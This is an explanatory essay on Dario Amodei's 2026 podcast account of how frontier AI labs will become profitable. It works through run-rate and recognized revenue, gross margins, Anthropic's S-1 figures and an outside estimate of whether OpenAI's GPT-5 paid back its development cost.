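# Dario Amodei's account of how frontier AI labs will make money (Dwarkesh Podcast, February 2026)

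## The interview and the accounting terms it uses

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models. Anthropic is a frontier lab, a company that trains models at or near the best available capability. At the start of 2026, neither Anthropic nor its main rival, OpenAI, had made a full-year profit. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview published on 13 February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on how such companies will make money when each generation of models costs more to train than the one before. Amodei answered with several rough numerical models, which he warned were not exact.

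Patel began his question by saying, "You've told investors that you plan to be profitable starting in 2028." Three months earlier, on 10 November 2025, the Wall Street Journal had reported from documents it had obtained that Anthropic expected to break even for the first time in 2028, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Leads OpenAI in Race to Profitability*. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had also moved the year in which it expected to become cash-flow positive from 2027 to 2028, because its costs were growing faster than its sales. Cash flow and profit are different measures (a customer who pays a year in advance adds cash now and revenue later), but both forecasts were for 2028. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) reported that OpenAI, by contrast, expected to lose about $74 billion on its operations that year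 and to reach meaningful profits by 2030.

Amodei did not defend the 2028 date with much conviction. He told Patel that it was "our attempt to do the best we can with investors", and that Anthropic could be profitable as early as 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. The date was awkward for him because of how advanced he expected AI to be by then.

### What Amodei expects from AI, and when

Amodei calls the technology he expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where it summarizes six properties. The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use everything a person can use at a computer, such as a keyboard, video and the internet. It can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. The resources that trained it can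 run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. The property about copies matters most for the economics, because it means a lab can use the same computing capacity either to train a model or to run one.

In the interview Amodei put the chance of reaching this point within ten years at 90%. His hunch, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing", was that it would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three. Fortune (2026) reported a similar estimate from a January 2026 essay, in which Amodei thought such systems might arrive within one to two years. The year 2028 is therefore towards the late end of his expectations, and he used it himself when Patel pushed him for a slow but plausible case. Whether such systems arrive in 2028 or earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it would begin to take profits at about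 the time its technology became most worth investing in.

"The end of the exponential" in the interview's title refers to the stage at which AI models match or pass human experts in general, though it can sound like a forecast that progress will stall. Amodei described models advancing from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a college student, and then to doctoral and professional work. Patel understood the phrase this way and asked why Amodei thought human-like AI was one year away rather than ten. Amodei separately expects training costs to stop multiplying at some point after the country of geniuses has arrived.

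### The terms

The examples use an imaginary lab that pays $10 billion a year for compute, the chips and data-center capacity that train and run models. Training means making a model, but Amodei uses the word for all research use of compute, including experiments. Inference means running a finished model to answer customers. If the lab spends $4 billion of its $10 billion on inference, its inference share, *s*, is 0.4, and the remaining 0.6 goes to training.

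Gross margin on inference, *g*, is the share of revenue left after the lab pays for the compute used to serve its customers. If the imaginary lab takes in $10 billion of revenue and spends $4 billion on that compute, *g* = (10 − 4) / 10, or 60%. This figure excludes the cost of training, so a lab can have an excellent gross margin and still lose a lot of money.

Operating income is revenue minus all running costs, including research and salaries. The imaginary lab has $6 billion left after paying for inference. It spends $6 billion on training and $1 billion on staff and everything else, so it makes an operating loss of $1 billion. Amodei calculates profit more simply in his own examples, subtracting only compute, not salaries.

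Net income is what remains after every item, including interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. For most companies it stays fairly close to operating income. *What is an income statement?*, from the US securities regulator (SEC), gives the example of a business with revenue of $835,000, a gross profit of $585,000 and an operating profit of $375,000, which interest and tax reduce to a net income of $291,000. A fast-growing AI lab, however, can have a net loss and an operating profit in the same period. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found a net loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026 alongside an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion, a figure that leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares. Most of the difference came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises,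 the notes become worth more, and the accounts record the increase as a loss although no cash leaves the business.

Revenue can also be reported in two ways. Recognized revenue is what a company has booked for a past period. Run-rate revenue, or annualized revenue, is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a year. If the imaginary lab booked $10 billion for the year, including $1.5 billion in December, it could announce a run rate of $18 billion. According to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplying monthly subscription revenue by 12, and adding the results.

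A company's annualized run rate can be far higher than its actual revenue when sales are climbing. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn* (2026) gives a reported run rate of more than $65 billion at the end of July 2026 and second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion, or about $46 billion a year. The revenue figures that Amodei gave Patel appear to be run rates. He spoke of $10 billion "in annualized revenue" at the beginning of 2026, and subtracting a year's costs from a run rate does not give that year's profit.

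Compute is measured either in dollars a year or in gigawatts (billions of watts) of data center electrical power. Amodei roughly estimated in his head that each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so the imaginary lab's $10 billion would pay for between two-thirds of a gigawatt and one gigawatt. Labs also sign compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for future capacity, often whether or not they use it. A five-year contract at $10 billion a year is a $50 billion commitment, a total that is easy to mistake for the yearly cost.

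### Patel's puzzle

Patel accepted that a single model can earn more than it cost, if one treats it as a separate company, but he objected that nobody can run a frontier lab that way. A lab can charge well above the cost of inference only while customers have no equally good alternative, and rivals catch up quickly. He said the leading labs were "shifting around the podium every few months", and that few technologies spread as fast as improvements in AI algorithms. He thought a lab that stopped training new models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins. To keep its income, it has to train the next model, which costs more. On this view, training is a permanent cost of staying in business, and it is hard to say when a lab would become profitable.

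The 2028 date made this worse. Patel argued that profit is a sign that other companies can do more with the money than the company that earned it. A lab about to employ millions of tireless researchers should have less reason than any other company to conclude that. If it reinvests everything, it keeps postponing profit. If it takes the profit, it seems to expect less from the next model than its chief executive has been saying in public. Patel told Amodei that Amodei's outlook seemed compatible with the view that AI is ten years away from generating trillions of dollars of value. Amodei replied, "That's just not my view."

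Rising training costs alone, however, are not enough to create this puzzle. Suppose a lab earns a gross profit of $6 billion in a year when it spends $9 billion on training its next model. If both figures triple the next year, the loss grows from $3 billion to $9 billion, and it will keep growing if the tripling continues. If gross profit triples while training costs only double, both reach $18 billion and the lab breaks even, other costs aside. Patel's argument therefore holds only if training costs grow at least as fast as gross profit. That may well have been the case in early 2026, but the growth rates could change.

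Amodei replied that each model already earns back its own cost, and that the company loses money because it is also paying for a much larger successor. He expects labs to settle on using about half of their compute for training, since further research spending brings diminishing returns. A lab that does so makes a profit if its gross margin is above one half. This requires demand to match the compute that the lab ordered a year or two earlier, so a bad forecast can turn a profitable year into a losing one. It also requires competition not to push the margin too low, and here Amodei relies on there being only three or four firms. Finally, growth in training costs has to slow, because until it does, the cost of the next model can use up everything the current one earns.

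### Whose numbers they are

Only some of Amodei's remarks were about Anthropic. He said that its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, that it was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players" on compute, and that it had better margins, which he linked to its focus on business customers. When Patel guessed that Anthropic might have ten gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, at a cost of $100 billion a year, Amodei answered that "these numbers are too small" and declined to give others.

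A second group of Amodei's statements was about the industry. He gave the price of a gigawatt, estimated how much capacity all the companies together were building, said that gross margins were already "very positive", and expected a handful of firms to share the market.

The dollar amounts in Amodei's worked examples do not describe any real company. He said of one example, "I'm just trying to make a toy model here," and later told Patel that he was using stylized numbers because he did not want to give information about Anthropic. However, he described the example in which half of compute goes to training as the economics of the industry "where we're projecting forward in a year or two", which is a prediction. He also said of the 50% figure, "That's not exactly our target", which sounds like a remark about Anthropic's own plans. He probably invented the amounts but meant the relationships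 between them seriously, above all that gross margins will exceed the share of compute that goes to training.

Amodei also had an interest in being believed. On 12 February 2026, the day before the interview appeared, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion and that its run-rate revenue was $14 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*, cited Brian Jackson of the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, who said that investors in AI were desperate for a return and that Anthropic's backers might reasonably be anxious. Nine months later, the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

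A chief executive in that position benefits if investors see today's losses as necessary for growth, and Amodei's account encourages that view. In his favor, he volunteered that the result for any given year "could swing wildly", which might deter investors. Anyone can check his arithmetic, but outsiders had to take his claims about margins on trust in February 2026, because Anthropic did not publish its S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, until 26 October.

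## How fast revenue grows and how the models are priced

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. He called this tenfold yearly growth "bizarre" and said that January 2026 alone had added "another few billion". The accounts in the S-1 that Anthropic later filed show much smaller numbers. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) gives recognized revenue as $41 million in 2023 and $4.6 billion in 2025.

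Both series can be right, because Amodei's figures appear to be year-end run rates, and a company growing this fast makes most of its sales in the last few months of the year. If a run rate climbs smoothly from one-tenth of *R* in January to *R* in December, revenue for the year is (*R* − *R*/10) / ln 10, or about 0.39*R*. A year-end run rate of $10 billion should therefore correspond to about $3.9 billion of recognized revenue. Anthropic recognized $4.6 billion, which is what would happen if sales picked up early in the year. For 2023 the formula gives $39 million, and the actual figure was $41 million, but the close match is partly luck because the company started that year with almost no revenue.

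The two series show about the same rate of growth. Recognized revenue grew about 112-fold between 2023 and 2025, or 10.6-fold a year.

### Capability and adoption

Amodei explained this growth with two curves, one for the models' capability, which rises very fast, and one for their adoption across the economy, which follows the first. He expects adoption to be much faster than for any previous technology, but "not infinitely fast".

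His main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and changing software. It is easy to set up, and a developer at a large company could technically start using it on the same day as one at a startup. But startups and enthusiasts adopt it many months before a large company that sells food. At the large company, lawyers have to approve the purchase and security staff have to clear the tool. An executive who wants to spend $50 million on it has to explain why to people two levels down, who have to plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. Someone may also have to change security permissions or rewrite an old program that checks code before release. Amodei said Anthropic was doing everything it could to grow 20-fold or 30-fold a year instead of tenfold, and he implied that such delays accounted for the gap.

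Medicine is slower still, because after a model invents a cure, a company has to manufacture it, test it on patients and get it through the regulator. Amodei pointed out that COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after scientists invented a vaccine. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow the country of geniuses by one or two years. He allowed that the delay could be as long as five years, but he was skeptical of that.

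Patel called this kind of argument "cope", an excuse people make when a model cannot do the job. Employers pay upwards of $50 trillion a year in wages, although hiring people is slow and risky. He argued that an AI worker should be easier to take on, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with its copies, and an employer could copy one that had proved itself. He suspected that if employers still prefer people, the models must lack something. He still pays people to pick the best clips from a transcript, a text-only task, because a model does "a seven-out-of-ten job" and he cannot train it over time as he would an employee.

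He also argued that real geniuses would earn far more right away, because they would not need to wait for customers. If JPMorgan or Moderna did not want them, they could start their own companies. Clinical trials would hold them back less than Amodei supposed, since most trials fail because the drug does not work, and better researchers would develop better drugs. They could also work on AI itself. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion worth of compute to run an actual country of geniuses.

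Amodei agreed that the country of geniuses does not exist yet, and said that everyone in Washington would know if it did. He said drug trials would go much faster than people are used to, but would still take time. His account of Claude Code explains why firms are slow to adopt the models that exist now. But to explain why trillions would not arrive immediately after 2028, he has to assume that similar delays would hold back much better models, and Patel's objection to this has some force. An old company's purchasing rules would not slow down a new company that AI runs from the start, though drug regulators and the time it takes to build a factory would slow down both companies. On this reasoning, the delay should be short in software and long in medicine, and a single figure for the whole economy does not show this difference.

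The S-1 partly supports Amodei. Lorica found that models released in the six months before September 2026 brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue, so existing customers switch to a new model within months. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year, so most of the growth probably came from existing customers widening their use. That fits Amodei's picture of a tool spreading through one department after another. It does not settle his argument with Patel, because the models also improved that year and customers may have spent more for that reason.

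### The forecast

Amodei told Patel that he found it hard to imagine revenue failing to reach the trillions before 2030. In the slowest case he found plausible, the country of geniuses arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions. He suspected it would happen sooner.

Going from $200 billion to $2 trillion in two years means multiplying revenue by about 3.2 each year. Amodei thought a country of geniuses might be compelling enough for revenue to grow "3-5x, or 10x, a year" even at hundreds of billions of dollars, and acknowledged that no company had ever done this. He was probably forecasting the combined revenue of all the labs, since he had just asked Patel to put Anthropic aside and consider the industry, but he could have meant Anthropic alone.

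### Paying by the token

Revenue on this scale also depends on what labs charge for. Labs sell much of their service to businesses through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. The customer pays for each token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Patel asked whether charging by the token would still make sense once a model could do the whole job of a remote worker.

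Amodei thought the API would last longer than many people expect. He said that while models are improving quickly, new uses keep becoming possible that were impossible three months earlier, and any finished product suits only a certain range of ability. A smarter model already makes little difference to the average person using a chatbot, he said, but it matters a great deal elsewhere. The API gives outsiders the newest model with very little built on top of it, so they can find uses that a lab selling only its own products would have to find itself. A thousand people can experiment, a hundred of them may found startups, ten of those may become big, and two or three may discover how most people will use that generation of models.

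Charging by usage doesn't account for how much tokens differ in value. Amodei said a model's advice to restart a broken Mac may be worth a dollar or a few cents, while its advice to a pharmaceutical company to move an aromatic ring from one end of a molecule to the other could be worth tens of millions of dollars. At a hypothetical price of $20 per million tokens, a 500-token answer would cost one cent in either case.

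Amodei therefore expected labs to try other arrangements alongside the API, including "pay for results" and payment by the hour, as for human labor. He did not know which would work. Both prices would be hard to set. Nobody knows what a change to a molecule is worth until trials end years later, and by then many other people have contributed to the drug. An hourly rate would have to account for the model's speed, which depends on how much hardware the lab gives it. A rival could also undercut a lab that charges according to value by selling a similar answer by the token. If labs cannot solve these problems, they will need to sell an extraordinary number of cheap tokens to earn trillions of dollars.

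Early in 2026, some people in the industry expected prices to rise. May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, told Axios in *Don't get used to cheap AI* that labs would raise prices when they went public "because they have to". The cost of generating text had been falling as chips and software became more efficient, but companies' total spending on AI kept growing. Axios described cheap consumer subscriptions as among the most heavily subsidized products.

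Anthropic's prices continued to fall. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts on new models and discounts in contracts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Amodei's prediction about usage pricing has held so far, at least at his own company. Most of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from tokens and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

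### Growth in 2026

Amodei told Patel in February that revenue could not keep growing tenfold a year forever, and guessed that the curve "bends somewhat this year". The quarterly accounts show when it did. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's amended S-1 of 2 November 2026. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) put revenue for the first half of 2025 at $1.16 billion. Subtracting that and the third quarter's revenue from the year's $4.6 billion gives the figure for the last quarter of 2025.

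| Quarter | Recognized revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | – |
| October to December 2025 | about $2.1 billion | about 50% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about 130% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Tenfold revenue growth in a year requires growth of about 78% every quarter. Anthropic grew much faster than that in the first half of 2026 and much slower in the third quarter. A company that grew 47% every quarter would multiply its revenue by 4.6 in a year.

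Whether Anthropic's revenue grows tenfold again in 2026 depends on the measure. Recognized revenue would have to reach $46 billion, ten times the 2025 total of $4.6 billion. MarketWatch put revenue for the first nine months at $33.2 billion, which leaves $12.8 billion for the last quarter. Anthropic would miss that only if sales fell by more than about 25% from the third quarter. If sales stayed level, the year would end at about $50 billion, nearly eleven times the 2025 total.

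Amodei's own measure is harder to meet, because Anthropic would have to go from a run rate of $10 billion to $100 billion by the end of December. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) puts the run rate at about $81 billion on 31 October, which left two months to grow another 23%, or about 11% a month. Ehsan calculated that it rose 14% in October, from about $71 billion. At that rate, it would reach roughly $105 billion by the end of the year. But in August and September it rose only about 4.5% a month, from the $65 billion reported for the end of July, and at that pace it would end the year near $88 billion.

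The October figure also needs some caution because a single strong month can raise the run rate quickly, and holidays can move it in either direction. It can also include sales to customers whom Anthropic later finds to be breaking its rules, a group that Lorica noted had accounted for 5% to 7% of recent revenue. The run rate could grow tenfold, but only if something close to October's pace continued through November and December.

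### Why the third quarter was slower

Anthropic added $6.8 billion of revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so its growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. The usual fall in percentage growth as a company gets bigger therefore does not fully explain the slowdown. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, estimated monthly revenue from news reports and concluded that the company had barely grown from July to September. However, the third quarter's growth of 47% is close to the roughly 50% of late 2025, so the first half of 2026 may have been the exception.

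Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed the slower growth on the products. He wrote that users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, its Fable model had problems with customer data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in summer. Both causes would be temporary, and he expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

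Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, raised the more worrying possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is close to saturation. Spending by the biggest customers provides some evidence for this. Ramp, a company that tracks business expenses, publishes an index based on transactions at more than 85,000 US businesses. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reported that, in Ramp's data, spending by the heaviest AI spenders peaked in July. If companies that adopted AI early have already found most of their uses for it, growth has to come from slower adopters, and Amodei's second curve would flatten.

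Lower prices explain only a small part of the change. Adding back the $600 million that Nolan reported would raise third-quarter growth from 47% to about 52%, still far below 144%. The real effect may be smaller, since some customers presumably used more because prices were lower. This calculation leaves out customers who left for a cheaper competitor.

OpenAI's results help somewhat to choose between these explanations. If Anthropic had lost ground only because its models were worse, OpenAI, its main rival, should have done unusually well. But OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September, when the market had expected nearly $70 billion, according to *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售* (吕, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That suggests demand across the industry was weaker than investors had hoped, although a company can miss investors' expectations and still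 be taking customers from a rival.

October's 14% rise favors the temporary causes, because customers returning from summer or trying better models might increase their spending that much in a month, while saturated customers normally would not. But one month is too little to rule out saturation, and Anthropic itself told investors in its prospectus, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates," according to MarketWatch.

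### What a trillion dollars would take

Amodei's forecast could come true with growth well below ten times a year. If Anthropic ended 2026 with a run rate of $100 billion, it could reach $1 trillion by the end of 2029 by growing about 2.15 times a year, or 21% a quarter. If its run rate stayed at October's $81 billion for the rest of 2026, it would need to grow 2.3 times a year. To book $1 trillion of recognized revenue during 2029, after about $50 billion in 2026, it would need to grow 2.7 times a year, or 28% a quarter. Growth was faster than any of these rates even in the disappointing third quarter.

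The forecast is easier to meet if Amodei meant the whole industry. Anthropic and OpenAI together had a run rate of about $120 billion at the end of September, excluding Google and others. This sum is rough because the two companies count revenue differently. *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, an article by 赵 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cites Goldman Sachs analysts who say that Anthropic includes everything customers spend through its cloud partners and records the partners' share as a cost, while OpenAI leaves that share out. Even so, the industry could reach the "low hundreds of billions" well before 2028. To go from $120 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2029, its revenue would need to slightly less than double each year.

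If Anthropic's revenue grew from $100 billion to $1 trillion by multiplying by 2.15 each year, the company would have to add more than $530 billion of annual revenue in the last year. If the price of a token also halved every year, the company would have to sell more than four times as many tokens each year as the year before. Still, $1 trillion is only 2% of the $50 trillion in wages that Patel cited.

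It is unclear how much of that value AI companies can collect. Lorica noted that Anthropic points to the more than $40 trillion of economic value that knowledge workers produce each year, but cautioned that this is not the same as revenue available to companies selling models. He also doubted that programmers, who have been unusually keen on AI, are a good guide to other customers. Companies may write more software and buy more tokens as software becomes cheaper to write, but an insurer that processes claims faster does not receive more of them, so the work may shrink. Lorica regards Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work beyond programming, as an important test of whether businesses will hand over longer and more complex tasks.

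## Profit on each model, loss for the company

Amodei explained the labs' losses to Patel with an example of two models, in which "each model makes money, but the company loses money." A lab spends $1 billion to train a model. The following year the model brings in $4 billion of revenue and costs $1 billion to run, a gross margin of 75%. After paying for the training, the lab has made $2 billion on it. But in that same year the lab spends $10 billion to train the next model, so it pays out $11 billion in total and loses $7 billion.

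The two results differ only in when the lab counts the cost of training. Amodei gets a $2 billion profit by matching a year's revenue with the cost of the earlier training that made it possible, much as a manufacturer spreads the cost of a factory over the years it is in use. US companies generally have to record research as an expense in the year they do it, so the lab's published accounts would show the $7 billion loss.

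### The example from August 2025

Amodei used an earlier version of the example in August 2025, when Stripe co-founder John Collison interviewed him for the podcast Cheeky Pint. In that version, each model costs ten times as much as the one before and earns twice its training cost the following year.

| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
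| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

By the end of 2025 this lab has lost $8.9 billion. Its two finished models made a combined profit of $1.1 billion, but the third has cost $10 billion and earned nothing yet. Its investors therefore depend almost entirely on a model that no customer has used. Amodei acknowledged that if models stopped improving, a lab would have spent a lot of money once and got nothing for it.

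He also left out the cost of inference, asking Collison to assume that a model would be profitable even with it included. If revenue is only twice the training cost, a profit requires a gross margin above 50%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, used news reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025 to earn $4.5 billion, a margin of 40%. At that margin, the lab would have $80 million of the $100 million model's $200 million in revenue left after paying for inference, and would lose $20 million on the model. In February 2026 Amodei included inference in the example, but he also raised revenue from twice the training cost to four times.

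Both versions need revenue to keep pace with training costs that rise tenfold. Amodei's reason for expecting this was that ten times the spending might raise a model from the level of a smart undergraduate to that of a smart doctoral student, and that pharmaceutical companies often say such a model is worth about ten times as much to them. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, doubted that customers would keep valuing improvements so highly as models became more expensive. If costs rose tenfold but revenue only fivefold, the $1 billion model would earn $1 billion instead of $2 billion and make a loss once the lab paid for inference.

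### The general rule

Let *T* be the cost of training the last model, *m* the revenue it earns for each dollar of *T*, *g* the gross margin on inference, and *k* the number of times more the next model costs. The model brings in *mT*, and the lab keeps *mgT* after paying for inference. This gives two results:

- The model earns *T*(*mg* − 1).
- The company earns *T*(*mg* − *k*).

Each dollar of training produces *mg* dollars of gross profit. In the February example *m* is 4 and *g* is 0.75, so *mg* is 3. With *T* at $1 billion and *k* at 10, the model earns $2 billion, but the company loses $7 billion because the next model costs $10 billion to train. The company would break even if the next model cost $3 billion and make $1 billion if it cost $2 billion. In the 2025 example *mg* is 2, because Amodei ignored inference costs, so the company breaks even only if the next model costs no more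 than twice as much to train.

If *m*, *g* and *k* stay the same, the loss in the February example remains 175% of revenue however large the lab becomes. If training costs stop rising, *k* is 1 and the company earns what the model earns.

The profit on a single model is therefore a rough forecast of what the company would earn once training costs level off. It overestimates those earnings because it leaves out salaries and marketing. If *mg* is below 1, a lab loses money even after training costs level off, so Amodei's argument depends on *mg* being above 1 at real labs.

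### GPT-5 as a test

In the most detailed outside test, *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated whether OpenAI's GPT-5 earned back the cost of developing it. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, so they counted everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. They called this the "GPT-5 bundle", and it included older models and ChatGPT subscriptions.

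Sevilla and colleagues estimated revenue of about $6.1 billion, based on reports that OpenAI first earned $1 billion in a month in July and was earning about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year. In the study's 6 March 2026 revision, inference cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of around $2 billion. Staff who worked on running the models cost another $1 billion, sales and marketing $0.5 billion, and offices and administration $0.2 billion. OpenAI therefore roughly broke even before paying for research. It also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under an earlier deal, which they left out because it is specific to OpenAI.

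To estimate the cost of development, they assumed that work on GPT-5 began only after OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months between the releases of o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 earned back $2 billion of that in four months, so *mg* was about 0.4. At that rate, $500 million of gross profit a month, OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover the cost.

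Collison had suggested to Amodei that models might pay for themselves in nine or twelve months, which Collison thought would be easy to finance. Amodei declined to make specific claims but said the business looked "very viable" model by model. GPT-5 would have paid for itself in nine to twelve months if it had stayed OpenAI's main model for long enough.

OpenAI's own accounts offer a check on these estimates. In June 2026, Zitron published figures from leaked audited documents, which the Financial Times verified, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. In *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, Garfinkle (2026) was inclined to reserve judgment until OpenAI published its own figures, but thought the leak contained nothing surprising.

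OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, almost exactly what Sevilla and colleagues had assumed. Research cost $19.18 billion, well above their estimate of $15 billion, and the cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, somewhat below the $8.8 billion they had assumed for inference. With these figures, their method implies that GPT-5 cost about $6.7 billion to develop and earned a gross profit of about $2.6 billion. The higher research cost and lower cost of revenue nearly cancel out, so *mg* is still about 0.4.

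The study's design has a weakness that better data would not fix. It counts all of OpenAI's revenue in one period and all of its research spending in the period just before, so the result is close to the company's ordinary accounts, except that the research spending comes from four months earlier. That spending was growing about 2.3-fold a year, so a four-month delay lowers the research cost by only about a quarter. Amodei's example uses a one-year delay. Comparing the $7.81 billion that OpenAI spent on research in 2024 with its 2025 gross profit of $5.57 billion raises *mg* to 0.71, so OpenAI comes much closer to recovering its research costs but still falls short.

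### Why OpenAI's gross margin ranges from 30% to 70%

Sevilla and colleagues revised the GPT-5 study, so two gross margins are in circulation. The January version estimated the cost of inference at about $3.2 billion, which gave a margin of 48%. In March they raised that estimate after receiving new information, and the study now gives a margin of about 30%, with a likely range of 25% to 45%. They also removed the computing cost of free users from sales and marketing, since their inference figure covers those users.

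Much of the disagreement among other published margins also comes from how they treat free users. OpenAI reportedly spent about $4.5 billion in 2025 on serving paying users and about $4 billion on serving free users. If only the cost of serving paying users is counted, the margin for the year is about 66%. This is close to OpenAI's internal "compute margin", which The Information reported and FutureSearch's *Is OpenAI Profitable?* (2024) cited in an August 2026 update.

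| Source | Period | Costs counted | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, January version | August to December 2025 | Inference of about $3.2 billion | 48% |
| Sevilla and colleagues, revised | August to December 2025 | Inference for paying and free users | about 30% |
| The Information, cited by FutureSearch | October 2025 | Computing for paying users only | about 70% |
| Audited accounts, from Zitron | All of 2025 | Cost of revenue | 43% |

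It is unclear how much of the spending on free users the audited 43% reflects. OpenAI recorded $5.73 billion of sales and marketing in 2025, far more than its spending on advertising and sales staff would suggest, and Sevilla and colleagues think the figure reported for the first half of the year included computing for free users. If the audited accounts treat that cost the same way, 43% is too high for a figure meant to reflect the cost of serving all users. On the other hand, only $527 million of the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main supplier of computing, fell under sales and marketing.

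The margin that includes free users is more useful for Amodei's argument, because a lab that offers a free product has to pay for it every month, however it classifies the expense. GPT-5 did much worse than the model in Amodei's example mainly because it brought in only about $1.20 of revenue for each dollar of research, against $4 in the example. Even with Amodei's margin of 75%, it would not have earned back its cost in four months.

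### How long a model earns

A model earns more for each dollar of training the longer it stays in use. Amodei's example model costs $1 billion to train and earns a gross profit of $3 billion over a year, or $250 million a month. If a better model replaced it after six months, it would make $500 million after training costs, instead of $2 billion over the full year. If it were replaced after four months, as GPT-5 was, it would break even.

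GPT-5's life was short because of competition. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook it within three months, and Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses value very quickly. Free or cheap open models could also shorten a model's life, and Dubach argued that Amodei's example doesn't account for them. If an open model matches a $10 billion model after six months, the lab may not have time to earn twice what it spent.

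Anthropic also earns most of its revenue from models only a few months old, and Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, thought that new models set off its growth. But when a lab replaces its own model and customers move to the new one, the company loses nothing, even though the old model looks less profitable on paper. A model's short life is a loss to the company only if customers go to a rival or the lab has to pay for a replacement sooner than planned.

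A new release may also be much cheaper than a model built from scratch. Sevilla and colleagues treated GPT-5.2 as a separate model because it had more recent knowledge and reportedly a new architecture, but they also tried counting it with GPT-5. By February 2026 the two together had earned a gross profit of about $4 billion and cost at least $7 billion to develop. Sevilla and colleagues thought the pair might break even with three more months of sales. At February's gross profit of $700 million a month, it would take a little over four months, and longer if development had cost more than $7 billion. Counting the two together raises *mg* from 0.4 to almost 0.6.

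Older models can keep making money after customers who want the best model have switched to newer ones. OpenAI's compute margin rose from 35% in January 2024 to about 70% in October 2025. FutureSearch attributed the rise to business contracts and a shift towards cheaper, older models, and found no improvement in the economics of the newest models. Prices for a given level of ability had fallen quickly, but frontier models had become more expensive to run because reasoning models generate many more tokens before they answer.

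### Which costs belong to a model

Research often benefits several generations of models. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 probably helped the company build GPT-5, and some of the work on GPT-5 will help with GPT-6. Sevilla and colleagues admit that there is no clean way to divide the cost of such research among models, and they left out everything OpenAI spent before April 2025.

Sharing research costs between models makes only a modest difference. Suppose half of the research in every four-month period benefits the current model and half benefits the next. GPT-5's share would then be $2.5 billion of the $5 billion OpenAI spent just before its release, plus about $1.9 billion, half of what OpenAI spent in the four months before that. Its total cost would fall from $5 billion to $4.4 billion, still more than twice its gross profit.

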